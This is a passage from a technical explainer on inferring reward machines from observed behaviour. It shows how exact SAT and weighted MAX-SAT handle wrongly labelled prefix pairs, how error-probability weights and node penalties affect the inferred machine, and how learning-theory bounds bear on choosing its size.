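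The four-node answer is not unique. The solver would find 24 solutions, which are four different machines, each repeated with its nodes renamed. The machines differ in where b leads after a or after ba, which none of the pairs determines. Weighted MAX-SAT can return to two nodes by violating the constraint from the wrong pair and accepting a penalty.

### Missing pairs and wrong pairs

Leaving out a correct pair does less harm than including one with a wrong label. If the observer has not found {b, ab}, three two-node machines fit the other two correct pairs. One is the true machine. Another no longer records that the robot used door a once the robot uses door b. The observer may pick a wrong machine, but the true one is still a candidate, and adding the missing pair would rule out the other two.

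When many correct pairs are missing, the inferred machine can be too small. If the observer of the patrol sees only prefixes of one or two propositions, no prefix reaches u3, and three nodes are enough to fit every pair. Longer prefixes correct this, because each new correct pair rules out some wrong machines but never the true one.

A wrong pair permanently rules out the true machine. If several machines of the true size fit the correct pairs, the solver may return one of the others, which has the right number of nodes but the wrong transitions. If only the true machine fits at that size, the solver needs more nodes. The patrol is in this second case at length 6. Wrongly separating AB from ABAB, which both lead to u2, would rule out all six four-node solutions. With a limit of four nodes, the solver would find no machine, and with a higher limit, any machine it found would have at least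 five.

Some wrong pairs rule out machines of every size. Under non-stuttering, AAABC and ABC lead to the same node in any machine, so a negative example made of these two is a contradiction. The observer can recognise such a pair without knowing the task, because its two prefixes become identical when consecutive repeated letters are merged. This check does not flag a pair such as {a, ba}, whose prefixes still differ after merging.

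A stricter statistical test rejects more wrong pairs but also discards some correct ones. This is often worthwhile under exact SAT, because a single wrong pair excludes the true machine, while a missing correct pair may be redundant.

### When the rewards are on record

Xu and colleagues use a similar search for an agent that can record the rewards it receives. Their data pair each sequence of propositions with its sequence of rewards. The solver looks for the smallest machine that reproduces every recorded reward, starting with one node and adding more. Deciding whether a machine with at most k nodes exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

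The learner also gathers its own data. It acts on its current machine and, when the rewards differ from the machine's output, adds that episode to the sample and solves again. Xu and colleagues prove that this eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one on every sequence the environment can produce, as long as episodes last at least

$$2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1) - 1$$

steps, where |U| is the number of nodes in the true machine. For an environment with 16 states and a four-node machine, that is 655,359 steps. The figure is so large because the proof first converts the environment into an automaton over propositions, which can have 2^|S| states. The loop-cutting argument of Shehab and colleagues keeps track of the environment state directly. It works here too, and would bring the requirement down to 256.

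Recorded rewards are more informative than negative examples, because each one fixes an output of the machine, whereas a negative example only separates two prefixes. But this also makes it easier for an error to leave no machine that fits the data. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes an agent with a wrong map of where propositions hold. Two routes produce the same observed propositions, but one ends with a reward of 1 and the other runs into obstacles and gets no reward. A reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same propositions, so no machine of any size fits both routes.

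Later work keeps the exact encoding but changes its contents. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds constraints that make the machine compatible with an automaton generated by a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) makes transitions depend on conditions that the solver checks directly against the observed state.

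For larger problems, Xu and colleagues replace the solver with a faster method. It starts with a tree in which every recorded prefix has its own node, then merges nodes as long as the result still fits the data. With this method, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but in their experiments the agent usually still learned an optimal policy.

### Learning the propositions as well

To learn the propositions from raw states, Shehab and colleagues (2026) add a variable for each state-proposition pair, and the solver finds their values together with the transitions. The sufficient length is again |S|·u_max², now counted in raw states. On the patrol grid, histories of up to nine states were enough to recover both the machine and the division of the grid into rooms. The solver found 36 solutions, all identical to the true one except for the names of the nodes or propositions.

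The drawback is the number of pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes for the patrol even at this length. Shehab and colleagues therefore also developed a method that chooses which histories to examine. It starts from the machines that fit all histories up to a modest length. For the patrol at length 6, there were 1,152 such machines. The method then takes a sample of these machines and looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of the sample sends to the same node and the other half sends to different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, that one comparison eliminates about half of the candidates.

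With samples of 200 machines and up to 250 comparisons at each length, 29 of 30 trials had found the true machine by length 13. When the histories were chosen at random, an average of 378 candidates remained. The selective method stored about 290,000 pairs instead of 414 million and took roughly half the time.

If the policies were only estimated, the same efficiency would make an error more harmful. If chance makes two equal policies look different, the solver discards every candidate that sends the two histories to the same node, including the true machine. Failing to detect a real difference adds no constraint, so the solver discards nothing.

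## Weighted MAX-SAT: letting some labels be broken at a cost

In exact SAT, a negative example that rests on one misleading sample is as binding as the rule that a proposition leads to only one node. Weighted MAX-SAT distinguishes between the two. Hard constraints must hold in every solution. Soft constraints may fail, but each has a weight, a positive number that counts against any solution that breaks it. The cost of a machine m is the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks:

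$$c(m) = \sum_{i\,:\,m \text{ breaks } i} w_i$$

The solver looks for a machine that satisfies all the hard constraints and minimises the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. *Revising the Implicit Hitting Set Solver MaxHS* (Justus, Berg and colleagues, 2026) also gives the equivalent form, in which the solver maximises the total weight of the soft constraints that hold. *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) describes a hard constraint as one with infinite weight.

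### Which constraints are soft

When working from demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues use weighted MAX-SAT, with the rules for a well-formed machine as hard constraints and the negative examples as soft ones. The result must be deterministic to count as a machine, but breaking a negative example only contradicts one interpretation of the data.

Non-stuttering is different, because it is an assumption about the task. If the observer makes it a hard constraint and the task lacks this property, no amount of evidence can correct the mistake. This would happen with the car that must stop for exactly one time unit.

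With soft pairs, the solver finds a machine at every size. Even a single node satisfies the hard rules, although it breaks every negative example. Exact SAT adds a node whenever it finds no solution. Here there is always a solution, so the observer needs another way to choose the number of nodes. For now, we take the number as given.

### The two-door example at two nodes

In the earlier example, a robot repeatedly leaves a hall through door a or door b, and its machine records only whether it has ever used door a. The observer has three correct pairs, {b, a}, {b, ab} and {b, ba}, and the wrong pair {a, ba}. Exact SAT needed four nodes to satisfy them all. Suppose that we allow only two nodes, keep non-stuttering as a hard rule, and give every pair a weight of 1. The nine possible machines then have these costs:

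| What the machine records | Pairs it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot has used door a (the true machine) | {a, ba} | 1 |
| Whether the robot has used door b | {b, ab}, {b, ba} | 2 |
| Which door the robot used last (two machines) | {b, ab}, {a, ba} | 2 |
| Nothing that separates the four prefixes (five machines) | all four | 4 |

The true machine is the only optimum, and the one pair it breaks is the wrong one.

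The solver can identify the wrong pair because the transitions connect the pairs to one another. Without the transitions, it could assign each prefix to either node. The pairs {b, a}, {b, ba} and {a, ba} cannot all hold with two nodes, but breaking any one of them would be enough, so nothing would favour breaking {a, ba} over the other two.

With transitions, a machine cannot break only {b, ba}. If it satisfies {b, a}, then a and b end at different nodes, so one of the doors keeps the machine at the start. If that door is a, the prefix ab ends where b ends, which breaks {b, ab}. If it is b, the prefix ba ends where a ends, which breaks {a, ba}. A machine also cannot break only {b, a}, because both doors would lead to the same node, non-stuttering would keep the machine there, and all four prefixes would end at that node.

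This argument depends on non-stuttering. Without it, there are 16 two-node machines, and three of them break only one pair. One of the three changes node every time the robot goes through either door, and it breaks {b, a}, which is a correct pair.

The pair {b, ba} was redundant when the data were clean, but here it decides the result. Without it, the true machine and the machine that records door b would each break one pair, and the solver could return either. Redundant labels are useful in MAX-SAT because they can outweigh wrong ones.

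### The tipping point

If the wrong pair has weight W and the others keep a weight of 1, the true machine breaks labels with a total weight of W, and the machine that records door b breaks labels with a total weight of 2. The solver therefore returns the true machine if W is below 2 and the wrong one if W is above 2, and the two tie if W is exactly 2. If the other pairs have different weights, the threshold for W is the combined weight of {b, ab} and {b, ba}. The weight of {b, a} has no effect because both machines satisfy that pair.

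The same reasoning applies to any set of labels. The true machine satisfies every correct pair and breaks every wrong one. It therefore has a lower cost than another machine m exactly when

$$\sum_{\substack{i \text{ correct}\\ m \text{ breaks } i}} w_i \;>\; \sum_{\substack{i \text{ wrong}\\ m \text{ satisfies } i}} w_i$$

A wrong pair that no machine can satisfy, such as AAABC with ABC under non-stuttering, appears on neither side. It adds the same penalty to every machine, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

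The share of wrong pairs in the log is therefore a poor predictor of whether the method will succeed. A thousand wrong pairs may have little effect on the answer if no single machine satisfies many of them, but ten can change it if they all fit the same wrong machine and few correct pairs contradict that machine.

### What equal weights imply

Shehab and colleagues do not give weights for their negative examples. They say the solver satisfies the maximum number of pairs, which is true in general only if the weights are equal. They use the solver Z3 for their SAT problems, and according to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, Z3 gives a soft constraint a weight of 1 by default. The weights are therefore probably all equal, in which case "weighted" refers only to the difference between hard and soft constraints.

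With equal weights, a pair that barely passes the statistical test counts as much as one with much stronger support. For example, with four actions and a gap of 1.0, the test's error bound is about 1 in 10,000 for 100 visits after each prefix, but about 4 in 10 billion for 200 visits.

Equal weights also favour distinctions between nodes that many prefixes reach. If 40 prefixes lead to one node and 30 to another, up to 1,200 negative examples can separate the two. If only two prefixes lead to a third node, at most 80 can separate it from the first. Merging the third node with the first therefore violates few examples, and a hundred wrong pairs elsewhere could make that merger part of the solution that violates the fewest. A rarely reached node may still be important to the task, as an emergency stop would be.

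### Weights from error probabilities

An observer who knows how reliable each label is can derive weights from that. Suppose that label i is wrong with probability p_i, independently of the other labels and whichever machine is the true one. If m is the true machine, the labels it breaks must be wrong and the labels it satisfies must be right. The probability of this combination is

$$\prod_{i \text{ satisfied}} (1-p_i)\prod_{i \text{ broken}} p_i \;=\; \prod_{i}(1-p_i)\prod_{i \text{ broken}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

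The first product on the right covers all the labels, so it is the same for every machine. Taking the negative logarithm of the rest gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_{i \text{ broken}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

If the observer considered all machines of the given size equally likely before seeing the labels, the machine with the lowest cost is the most probable after seeing them.

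A label with a 2 per cent chance of error gets a weight of ln 49, or 3.89, and one with a 30 per cent chance gets 0.85. One of the more reliable labels therefore outweighs four of the less reliable ones, but not five. A label with a 50 per cent chance of error gets a weight of zero because it carries no information. Above 50 per cent the weight is negative, and the label is evidence for its opposite.

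In the two-door example, suppose the observer assigns an error probability of 30 per cent to the wrong pair and 2 per cent to each correct pair. The true machine has a penalty of 0.85 and the machine that records door b has a penalty of 7.78, so the true machine is about a thousand times as probable. If the observer swaps these probabilities, the penalties become 3.89 and 1.69, and the solver returns the machine that records door b. With the correct pairs at 30 per cent, the solver returns the wrong machine whenever the observer puts the wrong pair's error probability below about 15.5 per cent.

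If every label has the same p below one half, the weights are equal and the optimum is the machine that breaks the fewest pairs. But p still determines how much to trust the answer. When p is 2 per cent, the true machine has a probability of 94 per cent among the nine candidates. When p is 30 per cent, it is still the optimum, but its probability is only 37 per cent.

The observer should not use the test's threshold α as p, because α is not the share of accepted pairs that are wrong. In the earlier example, where α = 0.001 but 10 per cent of the accepted pairs are wrong, using α would give each pair a weight of 6.91 instead of the correct 2.20.

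The value of p also should not fall towards zero as the number of visits grows, because some pairs are wrong due to influences missing from the log. If such influences account for 2 per cent of the accepted pairs, and nothing distinguishes those pairs from the rest, then p is at least 0.02 for every pair and no weight should exceed 3.89. In a long log, an observer who computed weights from the test alone would give some of the largest weights to systematic errors, a problem that equal weights at least avoid.

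Z3 can use these weights directly. The documentation on Docs.rs defines a soft constraint's weight as a positive rational penalty, and the tutorial *Objective functions in Z3* explains that Z3 converts decimal weights into rational numbers.

### Errors with a shared cause

We could multiply the probabilities only because we assumed the errors were independent. Errors in negative examples are seldom independent, because one bad estimate can affect every pair that uses it.

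Suppose the wrong pair {a, ba} arose because the sample after a was unrepresentative. That sample would probably also differ from the one after ab, producing a second wrong pair, {a, ab}. With two nodes and equal weights, this single bad estimate creates a four-way tie, because the true machine, the machine that records door b and the two machines that record the last door each break two pairs.

The error grows with the number of prefixes. If a badly estimated prefix leads to the same node as nine others, it can create nine wrong pairs. With p = 0.02 for each, the penalty for breaking all nine is 9 × 3.89, or about 35, which would be right if they were independent mistakes. But all nine come from one bad estimate, and if its probability was also 2 per cent, the penalty should be 3.89. The solver may break up to eight correct pairs of the same weight to avoid breaking the nine wrong ones.

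One remedy is to attach the cost to the estimate instead of the pair. For each prefix, the observer adds a true/false variable meaning "this estimate is bad". Setting it to true incurs a cost based on the probability that the estimate is bad. The negative example {σ, σ′} then becomes the hard constraint that either σ and σ′ lead to different nodes or the estimate after at least one of them is bad. Marking an estimate as bad costs the same however many pairs it affects, but it also discards the correct pairs that use it.

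In the two-door example, this reduces the four-way tie to a two-way tie. Either the estimate after a is bad and the true machine is right, or the estimate after b is bad and the machine that records door b is right. The five pairs cannot distinguish these cases, because swapping the door names gives the same five pairs, but the visit counts can. If the log has 60 visits after a and 500 after b, the estimate after a is more likely to be the bad one, so rejecting it carries a smaller penalty and the solver returns the true machine.

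This remedy does not work when one cause affects many prefixes. Suppose ten short and ten long prefixes lead to the same node, and a low battery changes the robot's behaviour after the long ones. The labels on all 100 pairs of a short and a long prefix may then be wrong, and they all fit a machine with an extra node for long prefixes. To explain these labels by bad estimates, the solver would have to mark at least ten estimates as bad. The observer needs to find the cause and model it, for example by adding the battery level to the state.

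### How solvers find the cheapest machine

Trying all nine machines was easy, but there are 4.3 billion possible four-node machines for the patrol, and the problem is NP-hard. MAX-SAT solvers repeatedly call modern SAT solvers and rely on their speed. Justus and colleagues divide the exact methods into four families.

**Improving solutions.** The solver finds any machine that satisfies the hard constraints, computes its cost, and then searches for one with a lower cost, repeating this until none exists. In the two-door example, it might find a machine of cost 4, then one of cost 2, then the true machine at cost 1. It then shows that no machine has a lower cost, so the true machine is optimal. An observer who runs out of time still has the best machine found so far.

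**Unsatisfiable cores.** The solver starts by requiring every soft constraint to hold. When this fails, the SAT solver returns a core, which is a set of soft constraints that cannot all hold together. At two nodes, {b, ab} and {a, ba} form a core because each fits only one machine and the two machines differ, so any solution must cost at least 1. The solver then relaxes the core so that one of its members may fail, and tries again. This time it finds the true machine at cost 1 and stops. With unequal weights, the lower bound rises by the smallest weight in the core. Sample code for Z3 hosted by Libre-Chip repeats this loop until no cores remain.

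**Hitting sets.** Every solution has to break at least one constraint from every core, so the constraints it breaks form a "hitting set" of the cores. An optimiser finds the cheapest hitting set for the cores discovered so far, and a SAT solver checks whether some machine breaks nothing outside that set. If none does, the SAT solver supplies another core and the loop repeats. The two-door example has two minimal cores at two nodes:

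- {b, ab} with {a, ba}
- {b, ba} with {a, ba}

Breaking {a, ba} resolves both conflicts. The only alternative is to break both {b, ab} and {b, ba}, so the optimal solution changes when the weight of {a, ba} exceeds the sum of their weights.

A branch-and-bound solver fixes variables one at a time and abandons a partial machine as soon as every way of completing it must carry a total penalty at least as high as that of the best machine found so far.

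Z3 uses MaxRes, a core-based algorithm, by default, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Topics*. After finding a core, MaxRes replaces its constraints with new ones that penalize only further violations. If each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, Z3 instead starts with the heaviest constraint and works down. With such weights, one label can override all the lighter ones combined, so an observer should not use them merely to rank labels by confidence.

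Soft constraints make the search larger, because a standard conversion adds a variable for each one to record whether the machine breaks it. For the patrol without non-stuttering, this adds 168,341 variables to the 64 for the transitions.

Justus and colleagues compared several solvers on 3,101 instances from the MaxSAT Evaluations of 2022 to 2024, with a limit of one hour and 28 gigabytes for each instance:

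| Solver | Main method | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| CASHWMaxSAT | Cores, with an integer-programming solver | 2,333 |
| EvalMaxSAT | Cores | 2,285 |
| MaxHS, revised, with the optimiser CPLEX | Hitting sets | 2,252 |
| WMaxCDCL | Branch and bound | 2,200 |
| MaxHS, revised, in exact arithmetic | Hitting sets | 2,118 |

The best solver left about a quarter of the instances unsolved. The methods also have different strengths, since the revised MaxHS solved 89 instances that CASHWMaxSAT did not. Z3 was not in the comparison, and these benchmarks are a poor guide to how long a particular reward machine would take to infer. Pan et al. (2025) report in *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* that CASHWMaxSAT also took the top two places in the exact weighted category of the 2024 evaluation.

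### What "optimal" guarantees

If a result is optimal, no machine with the chosen number of nodes breaks labels with a lower total weight, but another machine may tie with it, as in the four-way tie above. The observer can check for ties by adding a constraint that excludes the first machine and all its renamings, then solving again. If the weights are log-odds, the difference between the two machines' total broken weights shows how much more probable the first machine is. A difference of 3.89 means odds of 49 to 1, while a difference of 0.1 means that the two machines are almost equally probable.

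The guarantee also depends on the solver being correct. Anyone can verify a machine's cost by running each prefix through it and adding up the broken pairs, but verifying that no other machine has a lower cost is much harder. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page for a solver competition, warns of a similar problem. The organisers check every reported solution against the constraints, but when a solver claims that no solution exists, they can only check whether another solver found one.

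Paxian and Biere generated millions of random test problems for *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (2026) and found failures in almost all of 43 recent competition solvers, including incorrect claims about the optimal cost. The 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation made their test cases mandatory, which helped cut average failure rates by more than half.

Large weights can cause solvers to return wrong results. Solvers that read the standard competition format require whole-number weights, so an observer would have to enter 3.89 and 0.85 as, for example, 389 and 85. In about 1.5 million test runs, Justus and colleagues found no wrong results from the revised MaxHS with CPLEX when the weights added up to at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Above that total, rounding produced 20,936 wrong results. The exact-arithmetic mode produced none, but it solved fewer benchmark instances. For the 168,341 patrol pairs,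 a weight of 389 each gives a total of about 65 million, well below 2³². The total for the 414 million pairs from raw state histories would exceed it.

Some solvers can now output a proof that their solution is optimal, which a separate program can check. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2026) adds this to a leading branch-and-bound solver with limited overhead, although checking the proofs remains difficult. Such a proof covers only the solver's work, not whether the labels or their weights were right.

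### Compared with a stricter test

The observer could instead lower α until the wrong pairs disappear, and then use exact SAT. This works well when the errors come from chance and there are plenty of visits, because correct pairs then pass the stricter test easily. The solver also has fewer constraints. The proof that the recovered machine is equivalent to the true one applies again if no wrong pairs remain and the surviving pairs include all those the proof needs.

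But the threshold judges each pair separately, whereas MAX-SAT also uses the way the pairs fit together. Suppose that a hidden influence produced the wrong pair in the two-door example, and that the sums δ₁ + δ₂ from the test are as follows:

| Pair | δ₁ + δ₂ | Passes at α = 0.001 | Passes at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b, a} | 0.00000001 | yes | yes |
| {a, ba} (wrong) | 0.000001 | yes | yes |
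| {b, ba} | 0.0003 | yes | no |
| {b, ab} | 0.0005 | yes | no |

At α = 0.001, all four pairs pass, and MAX-SAT with equal weights returns the true machine at two nodes. At α = 0.0001, only {b, a} and {a, ba} remain. Exact SAT then finds only one two-node machine, the one that records door b. It breaks no constraints, so nothing in the result indicates a mistake. MAX-SAT returns the same wrong machine, because the stricter test has removed the two pairs that contradicted it. Lowering α to 0.0000001 removes the wrong pair, {a, ba}, but leaves only {b, a}, which four of the nine machines satisfy.

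The best threshold therefore depends on whether the pairs go to exact SAT or MAX-SAT. A strict threshold often suits exact SAT, but MAX-SAT needs the correct pairs to outweigh the wrong ones, so a looser threshold can give a better answer if the pairs it adds are mostly correct. Shehab and colleagues use α to screen the pairs and MAX-SAT to handle the wrong ones that remain.

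## Why the smallest model helps, and when it misleads

MAX-SAT returns a machine at every size, so the observer needs a rule for choosing the size. The usual rule is to prefer the smallest model. Xu and colleagues, whose learner always returns a machine with as few nodes as possible, call this "an Occam's razor strategy". It removes many wrong labels but can also remove part of the task.

### The two-door example by size

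In the two-door example, the true machine records whether the robot has ever used door a, and the observer has three correct pairs and the wrong pair {a, ba}. With equal weights and non-stuttering, the lowest cost at each size is as follows:

| Nodes | Fewest broken pairs | Machines that achieve it | Weight above which the wrong pair prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | the only machine | – |
| 2 | 1 | the true machine | 2 |
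| 3 | 1 | the true machine and several others | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | the four machines that exact SAT finds | 0 |

Minimising the number of broken pairs picks out the true machine only at two nodes. At three nodes, six other machines break just one pair, as does the true machine with an unused node, so the solver could return any of them. Three of the six split one of the true nodes in two and break the wrongly labelled pair. The other three break a correctly labelled pair, and one of these records which door the robot used first.

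The last column shows why. A machine with two nodes has to break two correct pairs to satisfy the wrong one. With three nodes it has to break only one correct pair, and with four it doesn't have to break any, so the best-fitting machine satisfies the wrong pair however little weight the observer gives that pair.

Allowing an extra node can never make the best fit to the pairs worse. We can take the best machine of any size and add a node that no proposition leads to, and the new machine breaks exactly the same pairs. An observer who compares sizes by broken pairs alone therefore never has a reason to prefer the smaller machine, and has to limit the number of nodes or add a penalty for each one.

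Other measures of fit can get worse as nodes are added. Shehab and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of mice in a maze, and measured the distance between the behaviour predicted from the recovered rewards and the recorded behaviour. The distance was 2.66 with two nodes and 2.71 for one of the three-node machines. This is only a weak reason to stop at two, because the distance for a policy of purely random moves was 2.97.

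### What a surplus node does to the rewards

A machine with too many nodes can still express the true reward. In the four-node machine from the exact encoding, the start node and y both mean that the robot hasn't yet used door a, while x and z both mean that it has. If the start node has the same rewards as y, and x has the same rewards as z, the machine gives the same rewards as the true two-node machine.

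This works for three of the four machines that exact SAT finds. In the fourth, door b leads from z back to y, so the prefixes b and bab end at the same node even though the robot has used door a in bab but not in b. No choice of rewards can fix this, and the four labels don't rule this machine out, so the solver may return it.

Even when the correct rewards are equal, the rewards inferred from the data rarely will be. In the entropy model, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. Suppose the robot makes each of two moves in half of its 400 visits to some state. The estimated logarithm then has a standard error of 0.1. If a surplus node splits the visits into two groups of 200, the standard error is about 0.14 for each group and 0.2 for the difference between them. The reward step then has to fit any chance difference between the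 groups by giving the nodes different rewards.

The problem is worse in practice, because the surplus node exists only if two samples looked different. Suppose the robot appeared to split its moves 75 to 25 after a and 25 to 75 after ba. That is a gap of 1.0, which passes the test with about 80 visits on each side if there are four actions. If x and z are given these frequencies, the relative value of the two moves differs by 2.2 between them, while completing a round in the patrol task gives a reward of only 1.

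### Counting the candidates

A machine with n nodes and k propositions has nk entries in its transition table, and each entry can be any of n nodes. There are therefore

$$n^{nk}$$

possible tables. With two propositions, this gives 16 tables for two nodes, 729 for three and 65,536 for four. Non-stuttering reduces these to 9, 100 and 1,681.

The more tables there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits by accident. Suppose that the observer's list contains m pairs of prefixes drawn at random, with no connection to any task. A table separates a random pair with probability at most 1 − 1/n, which it reaches only if it spreads the prefixes evenly over its nodes. The expected number of tables that separate all m pairs is therefore at most

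$$n^{nk}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{m}$$

For 20 random pairs and two propositions, this limit is about 0.000015 at two nodes, so if a two-node machine satisfies all 20 pairs, coincidence is a poor explanation. At four nodes the limit is about 208, so a perfect fit might be a coincidence. The limit rises partly because there are more tables and partly because each pair is easier to separate when there are more nodes to put its prefixes in.

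*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) connects the number of candidates to the length of their descriptions. A set is small exactly when a few bits can pick out any member. The 16 two-node tables take 4 bits each, the 65,536 four-node tables take 16, and the patrol's 4.3 billion take 32. When hypotheses take too many bits to describe, some will fit the data by chance.

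### How much data the count requires

Learning theory turns this argument into a sample size. Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of which is true, and sees m labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Here ε is the largest share of future examples on which the chosen rule may be wrong, and δ is the probability that the learner chooses a rule that is wrong more often.

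If all the labels are correct, a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of examples agrees with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding this up over N rules shows that any rule consistent with the data is good enough when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) shows that a learner succeeds if it can efficiently find a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with its observations.

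With wrong labels, perhaps no rule is consistent. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, therefore choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. In their model, each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, independently of everything else. A rule that is truly wrong on a share d of examples disagrees with the data when it errs and the label is correct, or when it is right and the label has flipped. Its expected rate of disagreement is

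$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. Every other rule disagrees at least as often, and worse rules disagree more. Random flips therefore leave the rules in the same order and only shrink the distance between them by the factor 1 − 2η. A rule with d ≥ ε is at least ε(1 − 2η) above the true one, so it cannot win if every observed rate is within half that distance of its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the N rules, shows that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

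$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where η_b is an upper limit on η that the learner knows. This is the form in which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the result. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds require these numbers of examples:

| Candidates | All labels correct | Up to 2% flipped | Up to 20% | Up to 40% |
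|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (two nodes, two propositions) | 58 | 1,403 | 3,590 | 32,308 |
| 65,536 (four nodes, two propositions) | 141 | 3,208 | 8,211 | 73,897 |
| 4.3 billion (four nodes, four propositions) | 252 | 5,615 | 14,372 | 129,348 |

The size of the machine has a limited effect because the requirement depends on N only through its logarithm. Going from 16 candidates to 4.3 billion multiplies the requirement by about four, while going from 20 to 40 per cent noise multiplies it by nine. The jump between the first two columns comes mostly from the method of proof, which replaces 1/ε with 1/ε². Angluin and Laird note that Laird later found a better bound that depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

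The learner doesn't have to know the noise rate η. The true rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and no rule is expected to do better, so the lowest observed rate of disagreement estimates η. Angluin and Laird start by guessing that η is at most 1/4, then raise the limit to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing more examples each time, until the lowest observed rate is safely below the limit. If there are too many candidate rules for the amount of data, the estimate comes out too low. In the two-door example, the lowest share of broken pairs is 25 per cent at two nodes, which happens to be right, and zero at four.

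### Where simplicity comes in

Both bounds depend on the number of candidate machines, not on their simplicity. Any 16 machines would work as well as the 16 smallest, provided that the observer fixed the list beforehand and it included the true one. For example, an observer who knew that a robot followed one of 16 particular routines, each with a dozen nodes, would need the same amount of data as in the first row of the table.

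Philosophers have debated what this implies for Occam's razor. Herrmann argued in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" learner, restricted to the most complex hypotheses, would do just as well, so the theorems do not justify preferring simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. But they agree with him that the theorems give no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also objects to treating such results as a proof of the razor.

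Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend ordering hypotheses by size as a practical method. An observer who doesn't know the true machine can't write down a short list that is certain to contain it, but can start with one node, keep adding more, and eventually reach the true size. This keeps the list as short as possible along the way. The argument seems right, but it only supports starting with small machines and doesn't guarantee that the first one to fit acceptably is true.

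### Why the bound does not carry over to pairs

The noise bound assumes that examples come with both kinds of label, which for reward machines would mean that some pairs are labelled "same node" and others "different node". The separation lemma supplies only "different node" labels. Suppose that 2 per cent of these are wrong. The true machine disagrees with that 2 per cent, while a machine with a separate node for every prefix disagrees with none. The true machine therefore no longer has the fewest expected disagreements, and adding more pairs doesn't help. Limiting the number of nodes partly makes up for the missing "same node" labels, because it forces some prefixes to share a node.

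The examples are also far from independent. The 86 prefixes give 3,655 pairs, more than the 3,590 examples listed in the table as necessary for 16 candidates at 20 per cent noise, but these pairs come from only 86 sets of action frequencies.

Unequal error rates can do harm even if the examples are independent. Angluin and Laird give a case in which the true rule classifies two items as positive. One item makes up 10 per cent of the examples, and its label is wrong 60 per cent of the time. The other makes up 90 per cent, and its label is wrong 48 per cent of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, but a rule that classifies only the rarer item as negative disagrees with 47.2 per cent, so the wrong rule fits a large enough sample better.

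Items whose labels are wrong more than half the time cause the damage. If every item's error rate stays below one half, the true rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, because the correct answer for each item agrees with the majority of its labels. Diochnos describes this more general case as Massart noise. The hidden influences from earlier sections don't satisfy this condition. For example, if a low battery changes the robot's behaviour after every long prefix, almost all the pairs it affects are wrong with enough visits.

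In a still harsher model, an adversary can replace a share η of the examples, including their labels, with anything it likes. Diochnos recounts a theorem of Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), or about 9 per cent for ε = 0.1. The proof uses two rules that differ only on one item, which makes up a share ε of the correct data. The adversary replaces examples only with this item, wrongly labelled. At η = ε/(1 + ε), the item's correct and wrong labels are equally common, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. A sensor or battery fault that affects only one distinction in the task can have the same result with few wrong labels overall, even without an adversary.

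### Charging for nodes

Instead of fixing the number of nodes, the observer can put a price on them. If each broken pair costs w and each node costs c, the best machines in the two-door example have these totals:

| Nodes | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4w + c |
| 2 | w + 2c |
| 3 | w + 3c |
| 4 | 4c |

Two nodes have a lower total penalty than four when w + 2c < 4c, which means w < 2c. They have a lower penalty than one when w > c/3. For any w between c/3 and 2c, the observer gets the true machine without knowing its size beforehand. Three nodes are never best, because the third adds c to the penalty and reduces nothing else.

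The observer still has to choose c, and can use description length to measure the machine's size and its errors in the same unit. The observer imagines sending the labels to someone else by describing a machine and then listing the labels it gets wrong. Picking out one table from N adds ln N to the length of this message, and each label the machine gets wrong adds its log-odds weight, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability that a label is wrong. With non-stuttering, the tables for one, two and four nodes add 0, 2.20 and 7.43. Two nodes therefore give a shorter message than four when the weight is below 5.23, and a shorter message than one when it is above 0.73. This means the observer should choose two nodes if p is between about 0.5 and 32 per cent. If p were lower than that, a single conflict would be good evidence of a larger machine.

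Exact SAT must fit every label, so it has to account for wrong ones with a more complex machine. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (Epstein, 2022) gives an upper bound on this complexity for ordinary yes-or-no labels. The expected length of the simplest classifier consistent with all the labels is no more than the length of the true rule plus the entropy of the labels given the examples. If 2 per cent of a thousand labels have flipped at random, that entropy is about 141 bits. The patrol's entire transition table takes only 32 bits, so most of a model that fits every label could describe mistakes.

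### Size depends on the description

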